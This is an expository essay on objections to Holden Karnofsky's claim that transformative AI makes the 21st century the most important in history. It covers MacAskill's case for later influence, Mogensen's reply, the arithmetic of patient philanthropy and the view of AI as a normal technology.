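# Objections to the argument that transformative AI makes this the most important century

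## The argument that AI makes this century decisive

The "most important century" hypothesis is the claim that people alive in the 21st century have more influence over the long-run future than people at any other time, because artificial intelligence able to do scientific research will probably arrive in their lifetimes or soon after. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the hypothesis its best-known form in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues in his summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, that such AI could bring about within decades a future that most people think is hundreds or thousands of years away.

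Several groups oppose the hypothesis, and each disputes particular steps of Karnofsky's reasoning but can accept the rest. Some philosophers who share his concern for the distant future think that later generations will know more, and so will do more good with the same money and effort. Researchers who study how technologies are adopted expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier inventions did. Other critics doubt that safeguarding the far future is worth as much as the hypothesis requires.

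Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, defines it more loosely as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He focuses on one kind, which he calls PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), meaning AI systems that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. Estimates of when such systems will arrive are called timelines, and forecasters usually give them as the probability of arrival by a given date.

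### From Sagan to Karnofsky

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan described the dangerous side of the idea. He suggested that the same sequence might recur on many worlds: life begins, intelligence evolves, and science very quickly gives the new species the means to save and to take lives on a vast scale. Some civilisations limit what their members may do with that power and survive what Sagan called the "time of perils", while others perish.

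Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher, wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He made the later claim because the world had never changed so fast, and because people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. He argued that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would outlive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he said it now seemed fairly likely that the observable universe held no other intelligent beings. In that case, he said, the present might be the critical point in the history of the universe, since only humanity could found a galaxy-wide civilisation, and it could still fail.

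MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes these passages and observes that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. The talk gives one argument, that a disaster such as a large asteroid impact could end a species living on a single planet, so the danger will fall once people have settled others. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a critic of the hypothesis, finds two worldviews behind it. On the first, named after Sagan, nuclear weapons began a period of unusually high risk, which either greater wisdom or the settlement of other planets will end within a few centuries. On the second, which he calls value lock-in, some future technology will let the agents alive at the time preserve their values indefinitely and so control the rest of history.

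Both worldviews rest on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. According to *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, an essay on the philosopher Toby Ord's website, humans have existed for about 300,000 years, Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion, and descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times longer than that. If most of the people who will ever live are still to come, an event that determines whether and how they live matters more than almost anything that affects only the present.

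The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the argument's vocabulary and its AI scenario. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* dates his work on the concept of existential risk to the early 2000s. The term covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people quite possibly the most important challenge humanity has ever faced, and "probably the last challenge we will ever face". MacAskill credits the underlying story to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that story, a machine improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself, and after perhaps only days or weeks it surpasses the rest of humanity combined. Its goals then determine how the resources of the accessible universe are used. Those goals reflect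 human values only if people have managed to align the machine with them.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) develops the time-of-perils view at length and puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six. Ord attributes almost two-thirds of that risk to misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues objectives people did not intend, which gives AI alone roughly a one in ten chance of ruining humanity's future this century. The question had also reached the general press by then, and the reference page *Hinge of history* lists articles in Vox in 2019 and on BBC Future in 2020.

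Karnofsky began his series in June 2021. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he explains that Open Philanthropy was by then making very large decisions about money and talent based on the hypothesis. The case for it existed only in conversations and loose documents, so sceptics had nothing to read and criticise. Open Philanthropy's researchers therefore wrote long technical reports on separate parts of the case, and Karnofsky combined the parts for a general reader. He claims almost no originality. On Cold Takes, he traces much of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, three researchers in the same circles, and calls the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky very influential.

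Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei leads. When he wrote the series, he was already married to Daniela Amodei, another of the company's founders, and the acknowledgements thank both Amodeis. He was also open that several of the reports he relied on came from the organisation he then helped to run.

### The steps of the argument

Written out with its links, Karnofsky's argument has five steps.

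1. AI that can do all the work of research (PASTA) will probably arrive before 2100.
2. PASTA would cause an explosion in scientific progress and economic growth.
3. Soon afterwards humans as they are now would cease to be the main force in world events. Digital people, misaligned AI or something equally unfamiliar would take their place.
4. That new force could build a stable civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years.
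5. What people do before and during the change affects which civilisation comes about, so this century offers an opportunity that will not return.

Karnofsky's case that PASTA can be built starts from the human brain. Brains do science, are small, and are made of cheap materials, so he sees no reason in principle why engineers could not build something that does the same work. He bases his dates mainly on "biological anchors", a method that estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power to train a model as large as a brain. His best guess in Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of the posts, is that PASTA will develop gradually rather than come from one giant project. Narrow systems would prove useful, attract money and yield data, and take on more of each job, until a combination of them could automate enough research to transform the world.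 In this respect he assumes less than Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because his argument does not require a single machine to outgrow all its rivals within weeks.

The explosion comes from a feedback loop. For most of economic history, Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes, more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. His illustration starts with eight units of food and eight ideas, and each idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5. The supply rises to 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, which feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas, and so on at a growing pace. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when populations stopped growing in step with wealth. Extra resources now make people richer but not much more numerous, so the flow of ideas no longer accelerates. PASTA would restore the loop, because extra resources could pay for more AI systems, which would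 produce the ideas. In standard growth models, he adds, a technology that fully automates innovation sends productivity to infinity within the century. Karnofsky takes infinity here to mean the fastest growth possible until the economy meets physical limits. In the interview, he says that progress that might otherwise take 100,000 years could then take ten years or even one.

Digital people, which are hypothetical computer simulations of persons, are the part of the argument most foreign to a newcomer. Karnofsky asks his interviewer to imagine a video game character, modeled on a real person, who grows more realistic with each edition until he does exactly what that person would do in any situation. Such a digital person could make copies of himself, run much faster than a human body allows, and live in any virtual surroundings. Karnofsky thinks it likely that digital people would be conscious.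 He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers in which a brain's neurons are replaced one by one with digital parts that fire in just the same way, until none of the original neurons remain. The owner of the brain would notice no change at any point. This does not prove that a simulation has experiences, and Karnofsky admits that everyone is confused about consciousness. He adds that only some of his conclusions would change if digital people turned out not to be conscious.

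Digital people matter to the argument because of their speed and numbers, as Karnofsky explains in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, a supplementary post on the same blog. The first digital people could soon multiply and work too fast for ordinary humans to follow, so the choice of who they are and what virtual conditions they start in could have lasting effects. Misaligned AI would end human control in a different way. If AI systems spread across the galaxy pursuing their own objectives, humanity and anything like it might permanently lose the chance to direct events.

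Karnofsky's series describes spacecraft that carry mining equipment to other planets, build robots and computers there, and use the light of local stars to support enormous populations. He estimates that filling the Milky Way would take about 1.4 billion years if ships travelled no faster than a fast existing spacecraft, and suspects that this is a large overestimate. On this argument, such a civilisation would be stable because ageing and death would no longer remove rulers, and because its founders could program virtual environments to reset themselves whenever society drifted in an unwanted direction, for instance when a ruler or a religion began to lose its hold.

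Karnofsky thinks it very unclear whether this development would be desirable. It could result in a utopia free of disease and poverty, a dystopia in which a few people hold absolute power over the rest, or something in between. He claims that the outcome is open and that people alive today can affect it. Earlier generations affected it too, since everything they did led up to the present, but he argues on Cold Takes that their effects were chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of people who act close to the transition. Influence is of little use to people who cannot predict its effects, and he concedes that people today also have this problem, because it is hard to say whether many actions would make matters better or worse. The series therefore ends with a "call to vigilance" and recommends only steps that look helpful under many different assumptions.

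Two supplementary posts in the collected edition have "weak point" in their titles. One is about the step from PASTA to explosive progress, and how fully research must be automated before that progress follows. The other is about the step to a stable galactic civilisation, and lock-in, the process by which features of a society such as its rulers or values become fixed for an extremely long time. Karnofsky acknowledges that he could have done more on both and does not say which weakness is worse. He says he is far from confident about lock-in, but believes that most of the spirit of the hypothesis would survive without it.

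### Why Karnofsky thinks the present is already abnormal

For many years Karnofsky himself did not believe the argument, mainly because, he says, claiming to live at such a special time sounds like a delusion of grandeur. Any given century has a very low prior probability of being the most important. He responds with two observations about the present that do not depend on forecasts of AI.

One part of the argument concerns humanity's place in the history of the galaxy, assuming that humans or their descendants will one day settle it. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, an early post in the series, Karnofsky plots this history on a timeline billions of years long and asks what changes if expansion comes later than he expects. Someone who thinks AI is overrated might put it 500 years away. Someone more pessimistic might expect civilisations to fall and rise again for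 100,000 years first. Either delay would be less than a pixel wide on the timeline. People alive now would still be among the first of an immense number of people, living in the brief period when a nearly lifeless galaxy begins to fill.

Avoiding this conclusion requires believing that nobody will ever settle the galaxy, which Karnofsky also finds strange. Humans built their first computers and spacecraft less than a century ago, and he thinks it is bold to claim so early that their descendants will never go far. Still, the position is not absurd, since travel between stars might prove impossible in practice, its opponents might always be able to prevent it, or humanity might destroy itself first and leave no intelligent machines behind.

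The observation also applies equally to all thousand centuries in the same hundred-thousand-year pixel. Karnofsky acknowledges this limit when he grants that the slower view does not have the same urgency for the present generation. Being early makes the era special, but to single out this century he needs something that happens faster.

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that today's economic growth cannot last another 8,200 years, adapting a calculation that goes back to the economist Robin Hanson. Growth of 2% a year, a fair guess for the richest economies, doubles output about every 35 years. Over 8,200 years it multiplies output by 1.02⁸²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰. The Milky Way has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Karnofsky gets this limit by taking the highest listed estimate of the galaxy's mass and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element, which gives about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Nothing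 from Earth could get beyond the galaxy in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

MacAskill calculates that if output grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would reach 10¹⁹ times present world output for every atom in the galaxy. That growth would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶, so his figure implies about 10⁶⁷ atoms. Karnofsky's higher count gives a result nearer 10¹⁶. The difference hardly matters, because 2% growth multiplies output by 1,000 in about 350 years. Karnofsky also cites a similar calculation for energy, which gives a much earlier limit. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

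Some readers objected that growing wealth need not require more matter, since people might come to value the same atoms more and more. In a supplementary post in the collected edition, Karnofsky replies by supposing a second of experience worth as much as a year of today's world output. He then imagines a year of such seconds, and a person living that year for every atom in the galaxy. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach even this size in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) For growth to continue at that rate, each life would then have to become billions of times better again within little more than a thousand years. Without calling this impossible, he asks why anyone would expect it when the trend is only a couple of hundred years old.

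Growth must therefore change at some point, and Karnofsky sees three ways this could happen. Growth could fade into stagnation. It could explode, in which case it would reach its limits very soon. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20. Or a catastrophe could make civilisation collapse permanently. In each case, the present century should rank among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. Scientific discoveries are also concentrated near the present. Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery begins in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky admits that reference works may favour the recent past but thinks the general impression is right.

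Readers also asked why they should care about a limit thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers that he tries to look at the charts as an observer billions of years old would. To that observer, the present rate of growth has only just begun, so assuming that the next century will resemble the last looks like a guess based on a very short record.

The calculation refutes that assumption, but it is much weaker evidence that the change will come soon. Growth could stagnate over the next two thousand years without exceeding any physical limit, and the present would then be the high point of growth without being decisive for anything. MacAskill considers rapid growth the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential, but he objects that it does not favour this century over others in the next few millennia. Karnofsky's case for this century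 therefore depends on PASTA.

### The overall probability

In August 2021 Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI of the PASTA kind arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it arrives, he thinks it at least 50% likely that humans will soon cease to be the main force in events. If that happens, he thinks it at least 50% likely that whatever replaces them will be able to create a stable galactic civilisation. Multiplying the last two estimates gives at least 25%, which matches his figure on Cold Takes for the more demanding of his two senses of "most important". That sense concerns all intelligent life in the galaxy, while the less demanding one concerns only humanity.

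The multiplication is short:

- for humanity, 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or about 33%;
- for all intelligent life in the galaxy, 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17%.

Karnofsky's summary is "a 15-30% chance". His footnote ties that range to the two conditional claims, so each end is the estimate for one claim, and the range is not a margin of error. The two figures match the products after some rounding down. Strictly, the upper figure is slightly too low, because "at least 50%" makes 33% a minimum, but he offers all these numbers as rough, and the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in each.

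The first number is the easiest to vary because Karnofsky gives a range he considers reasonable. In the collected edition, he says he would have some sympathy with a probability for 2100 as low as one in three or as high as 90%, but would have trouble understanding anything outside those bounds. The results below vary this number and keep his conditional estimates unchanged.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2100 | Most important for humanity | Most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy |
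|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (lowest he finds reasonable) | 17% | 8% |
| 2 in 3 (his own estimate) | 33% | 17% |
| 90% (highest he finds reasonable) | 45% | 23% |

Disagreement about dates within those bounds therefore changes the answer by a factor of less than three. The conditional estimates deserve at least as much attention, and Karnofsky defends them less fully. He spends several posts on the two-thirds estimate, supporting it with reports and a survey. The two estimates of one-half are round numbers for events with no precedent, and they have to account for both of the weak points he names.

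Karnofsky gives no separate probability for the last step. In one post he assigns his first 50% to the end of human predominance, and in the other he assigns the same 50% to the claim that this century is humanity's best opportunity to shape that event. The second claim is stronger, because the transition could happen without anyone being able to steer it in a direction they could foresee. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that people could foresee and steer the transition would have to halve both results, to about 17% and 8%.

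Karnofsky would not give up the project over a change of that size. He says he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a wake-up call, and that the series would still be right in an important sense if a more remarkable century came billions of years from now. He does, however, want the probability to be substantial. Others might say that a 0.1% chance would justify much the same decisions, given the stakes, but he told his interviewer that he was not really sure it would.

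## The view that later generations will have more influence

MacAskill argues that people with money or time to give should generally invest it for later generations to use rather than spend it now. If he is right, this century could be full of dramatic events and still be a poor time to spend. He does not rule out that AI will one day determine how the distant future goes.

### Influence as good done per unit spent

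MacAskill defines the "influentialness" of a time as the amount of good that a person can expect to do then by spending one unit of resources directly rather than investing it. He treats it as the scale factor in a model by Philip Trammell, an economics researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In that model, the good a philanthropist does at a given date depends on how much she spends, how quickly the returns shrink as spending rises, and the scale factor, which reflects the opportunities of that date.

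In an earlier version of the definition, from *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a longtermist altruist in each of two periods and a spare unit of resources that can go to either of them, but that the recipient must spend on direct work. The more influential period is the one to which a donor today would rather send the unit. Because money does not keep its meaning over such spans of time, he suggests one megajoule of usable stored energy as a working unit, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

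This measure of influence counts the good that a person could expect to do, whether or not she does it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, had the chance to discourage him from entering politics, and chose not to. That person had great influence by this measure, even though she changed nothing. Influence also requires knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have altered the course of human history, but had no way of knowing it, had little influence despite living at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time.

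Influentialness also differs from the importance of a period's events. MacAskill observes in the 2019 post that the 20th century may have been more important than the 17th, but the 17th had only about a fifth as many people, so a single altruist might have achieved more then.

He leaves investment out of the measure because, if savings reliably grew, the earliest generation could always claim to do the most good. It could leave a larger sum to whichever later generation had the best opportunities. Comparing direct spending alone shows which generation has those opportunities.

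MacAskill compares people at different times using the standard analysis of the value of information, with the probabilities held by the person who decides today. Suppose a donor thinks she has a 60% chance of finding the right use for a unit of resources. The right use does 1 unit of good and any other use does none, so she expects to do 0.6. If she thinks a later person would have an 80% chance, passing the unit on has an expected value of 0.8, so she should pass it on and be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of good to do so.

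The same arithmetic applies when opportunities change but knowledge does not. If the donor's best option today is worth 1, and a later person's best option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, waiting is worth 1.25 and she should wait. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, waiting is worth 0.65 and she should spend. MacAskill admits it is somewhat cold-hearted to think of future people as machines for converting resources into good outcomes.

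A donor cannot send money to the past, and probably cannot send it a million years ahead. MacAskill therefore concedes that practical decisions depend on how the present compares with times that resources can reach, perhaps the next thousand years. His separate argument that the hypothesis has a tiny prior probability concerns the whole of history, which is a wider comparison than the decision to spend or save requires.

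### Why influence should keep growing

MacAskill argues by induction from the past. People's influence has grown over the centuries, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should continue to grow, so people in the future should have more influence than people today.

MacAskill's clearest comparison is with 1600. A well-educated European of that time believed that witches could summon storms, that there were werewolves in Belgium and that piles of straw produced mice. She could not have known how long humanity might last. Nobody knew of the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes or could have done anything about it. MacAskill gives most weight to moral beliefs. People in 1600 thought that women and people of other races and religions had lower moral standing than European Christian men, and they regarded slavery as natural and just. Someone who spent a fortune on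 the good causes of 1600 would have spent much of it on things that people today consider worthless or wrong, so MacAskill would prefer that she had passed it on to later generations.

MacAskill grants that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear-cut, because people could already have known about some dangers from new technology. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and reached a consensus on human-caused climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, was shown to work well only in the decade before he wrote, and its success gave researchers a better idea of what useful safety work might look like. Population ethics, which studies how to value the creation of new people, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill doubts that, without this field, anyone would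 reliably have prioritized reducing existential risk over other causes.

The pattern also holds for donors who care only about their contemporaries. In the 1920s, donors could not buy cheap life-saving medicines for the world's poorest people, because the technology did not exist. By the 1970s they could, and smallpox eradication proved extremely cost-effective, but they had no reliable way to identify such successes in advance.

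MacAskill notes that researchers do not know how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how likely civilisation would be to recover from a smaller one. They know little about how to forecast more than a few years ahead, and philosophers have no good theory of how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Answering any of these questions could redirect a great deal of money.

The present does have advantages that a civilisation spread across the stars would lack. The world economy is small by comparison, so each unit of resources is a larger share of the whole, and one person can communicate almost instantly with nearly anyone else. MacAskill accepts this as a strong reason to think our era is unusual. But he expects people to stay mainly on Earth for perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of years, and even a civilisation that reached the asteroid belt could send a signal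 from one side to the other in about an hour. People living in 2300 would probably have the same advantages and know more than people do now.

The induction is more secure for science than for morality. In the 2019 post, MacAskill acknowledges that it depends on what moral values are. The Victorians understood little about how to improve the distant future by their own standards, but they might still have preferred to try, because their descendants would spend the money on aims the Victorians rejected. Waiting to spend the money gives people time to discover moral truths, if there are any, but a donor who simply wants her own values to prevail would be leaving the decision to people who may not share them.

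*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a commentary on the paper, raises the possibility that changes in moral views are only fashion, and that recent societies seem better because they think more like ours. It also points out that belief in moral progress can favour spending now. Few people care much about the far future, so early donors can take good opportunities that others neglect. Those opportunities will be harder to find if concern for the future becomes common.

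MacAskill does not recommend waiting forever, because he expects the growth of understanding to slow down and every generation of delay leaves less of the future to improve. The 2019 post suggests some later occasions for spending, such as the founding of a world government or the first settlement of other solar systems. Nations and companies might auction ownership of those systems, and most bidders would offer little because the returns would take so long to arrive. Patient altruists could then buy influence over the future cheaply. MacAskill compares this with the Louisiana Purchase, in which the United States paid about $250 million in today's money for what is now 23.3% of its territory.

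### Investing against spending now

Compound growth strengthens the case for delay. At a real return of 5% a year, savings grow about 17,000-fold over 200 years. A gift of $1,000 would become $17 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*. The rest of the world would also be richer, but MacAskill points out that investments tend to grow faster than the economy. If the gap is one percentage point, the savings would equal about seven times as large a share of world output as they do now. He counts both saving money and spending time persuading others to adopt impartial altruism as investment.

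*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* attributes the market's high reward for waiting to impatience. Most people prefer to have good things sooner simply because it is sooner (RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference"), so interest rates must compensate lenders for waiting. A philanthropist who cares equally about people at all dates earns this compensation without minding the wait.

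Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concludes from a formal model that, under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should usually invest most of their resources, whether they want to help people in the near term or improve the distant future. He finds that when other funders are active, a patient philanthropist often does best to invest everything until she is rich enough to bring about her preferred timing of spending through subsidies.

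Savings can also be lost if a government seizes the fund or later trustees stop caring about its purpose. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* proposes a rough correction: subtract the yearly chance of loss from the growth rate. A fund with a 1% chance each year of losing everything has a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of surviving for 200 years, which reduces the expected multiple from 17,000 to about 2,300. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* notes that splitting the money among several funds makes total loss less likely but does not restore the expected return.

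A decisive event in the near future weakens the case for investing far more. If an event ten years from now will settle the long-run future, savings that earn 5% a year will have grown only by a factor of 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6, by then.

| Case, at a 5% annual return | Expected multiple |
|---|---|
| 200 years with no risk of loss | 17,000 |
| 200 years with a 1% yearly chance of losing everything | 2,300 |
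| 10 years, followed by a decisive event | 1.6 |

Each multiple is how much better today's opportunities must be to justify spending now. In the middle case, a unit of resources would have to do more than 2,300 times as much good today as in 200 years. In the last case, 1.6 times as much would be enough. If the donor would also learn enough in ten years to raise her chance of deciding well from 60% to 80%, waiting would do about 2.2 times as much good as spending today, assuming equally good opportunities. But money that arrives well before a decisive event could easily do more than twice as much good as money that arrives just in time, because research and new institutions need years to mature.

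The larger multiples also depend on each additional dollar doing as much good as the one before. If the good done grew only with the square root of spending, 17,000 times the money would do about 130 times as much good.

Nobody knows when a decisive event will come. Suppose each year has the same chance of bringing one, after which savings are worthless. At a 5% return, the expected value of savings still rises as long as that chance is below about 4.8% a year. Karnofsky's 2021 estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 averages about 1.8% a year, so savings would grow in expectation by a little over 3% a year even if such AI made them worthless. His estimate alone therefore does not defeat the case for investing. But all the expected gain comes from futures in which such AI has not arrived. A donor who thinks that money spent before the transition could do thousands of times more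 good than money spent in those futures should spend it now.

MacAskill leaves this yearly risk out of his definition of influentialness because Trammell's model treats it as part of the discount rate. *Some initial thoughts* calls that choice "pretty weird", since the risk clearly affects how important the present is. The choice also weakens the link between MacAskill's measure and his advice. Even if later people are more influential by his definition, a donor might do better to spend now, because her savings might never reach them.

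### Mogensen's reply

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes the induction in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). He argues that because causes come before their effects, people in 1600 shaped everyone who came after them, including today's altruists, so it is surprising to claim that later people have more influence. He thinks the claim can be true only in a technical sense of influence that excludes the good people do by shaping their successors, counting it as investment instead.

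He also finds MacAskill's evidence for the trend weak. MacAskill compares several past dates with the present, but gives little evidence that people in 1600, for example, had more influence than people centuries before them. A single recent jump in influence would also fit these comparisons, and would be weaker grounds for expecting influence to keep growing.

Another difficulty is that MacAskill measures expected good using the probabilities that people today would assign. People today know which actions in 1600 would have helped, so by their probabilities someone in 1600 could have done a great deal of good, even if she didn't know it. Mistaken moral beliefs raise the same problem, because they lead people to choose badly but don't remove the good options.

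Mogensen offers a repair, which he credits to an anonymous referee and Ben Eggleston. Suppose the person in 1600 had tried to do the most good. Her own beliefs determine what she would have chosen, but the good it would have done is estimated from today's beliefs. On this reading, ignorance does reduce influence. MacAskill's 2019 definition is already close to this. It concerns what a donor today would expect from a gift to a longtermist in another period, who would have to act on what she knew. The comparison with 1600 therefore needs only a change of wording to meet this objection.

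The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he mentions shaping lasting values through religious institutions as a possible opportunity for direct work in 1600. Mogensen asks why these are classified differently, and how to classify spending money on recruitment or making existing altruists more powerful without adding to their number. If investing means using resources for a distant benefit, which is the natural definition, then almost all longtermist work is investment, because longtermists do nearly everything for distant benefits. Whether they should invest would then be a trivial question.

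The line between investing and acting directly might be better drawn by who makes the final choice. A donor who buys shares or recruits altruists is investing, because someone later makes the choice, while a donor who pays for an asteroid defence is acting directly. Longtermists would still have a real decision to make between the two. However, much of what Karnofsky's supporters do now would count as investment, because research on AI risks and the training of researchers mostly help later people to decide. MacAskill suggests in his 2019 post that research in social science and moral philosophy may be unusually promising if the present is not exceptional. Someone persuaded by Karnofsky could follow that suggestion without changing much of what they do.

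Mogensen also raises an objection that would hold even if the line were clear. A donor today has to choose between spending now and investing, and she cannot decide by comparing direct spending in 1600 with direct spending now. The good that people can do by investing has probably grown too. If it had always exactly matched the good they could do by spending, influentialness would have risen for centuries without giving anyone a reason to save.

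That could happen only if much of what people saved never reached their heirs. If savings had reliably grown and passed to people with better opportunities, investing would have been better than spending at every date. Mogensen's example thus shows that MacAskill's argument needs more than the historical trend. It also requires that savings reach later people while the important decisions are still open. The reply doesn't refute MacAskill's claim that later people will know better how to use resources, but his advice to save depends on how long those decisions stay open.

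### How MacAskill's view has changed

In 2019 MacAskill estimated a 0.1% to 1% chance that people are living at the most influential time in history, though he admitted that the range felt made-up and unstable. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, report that AI had come to stand out less to him as a pivotal technology. At the time, he was urging the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to take more care over its ideas and culture and not to pursue growth as a start-up would. He argued that ideas can spread for a century or two, and that few other things people do now have such reliable effects so far into the future.

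By 2025 William MacAskill had changed his mind about both AI and how influential the present is. In a part of an interview headed "Will was wrong(ish)", he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, that he took quite seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years. He took even more seriously the prospect that very rapid technological change would follow soon afterwards.

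One of his two reasons is an informal test of two ways of reasoning. He had assumed that the present is not special and that broad trends will continue. Others tried to understand the mechanisms behind events and followed particular trends to their conclusions, even when these seemed strange. He thinks the second group made better predictions about the coronavirus pandemic, the arrival of a vaccine, solar power and progress in AI. He regrets not running the test more formally, and he acknowledges that superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting competitions, do not share many of his views. Four successes picked out afterwards are weak evidence about a change with no precedent.

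The other reason is the evidence about AI itself. AI models had begun to do well on tests of machine-learning research, and developers were rapidly increasing the computing power they used and the efficiency of their methods. MacAskill adds that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He therefore expects unusually fast progress over five to ten years. In 2020 he objected that rapid economic growth does not favour this century over the next few. The one-time surge in investment does favour the coming decade over later ones, but it does not show that people now know how to use the opportunity well.

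Neither reason contradicts his earlier claim that later people will know more. If AI speeds up research, much better advice could be available within years, so people might again be tempted to wait, though for less time. They could leave the hard problems to advanced AI systems once these existed and shared human goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that they cannot always do so. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill says that waiting for such systems makes sense for many problems but not all. He expects governments to adopt AI advice slowly and human decision-making to speed up less than the technology. He points out that if the past hundred years of events had happened in ten, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

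Some choices would also be hard to reverse, even with good advice later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends acting now to keep a small group from gaining lasting control, for instance by spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. It also recommends building AI tools that improve collective decisions, so that they are ready when people need them. This second proposal still follows the logic of MacAskill's earlier work, since it is meant to help later people choose well. In the interview he also recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, which would give people more time to learn before they have to decide.

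## The view that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did

Steam power, electricity and computers each took decades to change the world economy. Some computer scientists and economists expect the same of AI. They class it as a general-purpose technology, one that begins with much room for improvement and is eventually used in almost every industry. If they are right, growth will not explode and people will remain in charge, so Karnofsky's second and third steps fail. There would then be no more reason to call this century decisive than the nineteenth, which had railways and the first electric power stations.

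Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its economic effects will take decades even if its abilities improve quickly. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written five months later, they found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model had won them new readers, since their forecast never depended on progress stalling. They add that a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against it.

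### How large a change the hypothesis requires

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels of change that AI might cause. All three are "practically irreversible", meaning that no group, however motivated, would have the knowledge and resources to undo them. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life and raise productivity throughout the economy, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would also change the long-run trends in measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

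Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs at the radical level, with the industrial revolution, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative" for change on the level of electricity. They rank the industrial revolution higher because world output and war-making capacity, which they chart over nearly four thousand years, both turn sharply upward at that point, and because no single later technology had so broad an effect. They hesitate to credit steam alone, since historians mostly attribute the change to a cluster of technologies. AI may also be such a cluster, as it includes language processing, computer vision and robotics.

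Karnofsky's argument for a pivotal century requires more than the highest level of impact, because a change only as large as the industrial revolution would put this century on a par with the nineteenth. It requires AI to end human control of events or permanently determine what happens afterwards, neither of which steam power did.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity suggests the middle level. But they also expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI systems and specifying their tasks, which they compare to machines taking over manual labour after the Industrial Revolution. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if systems close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) will replace humans in much of what they do within a few decades.

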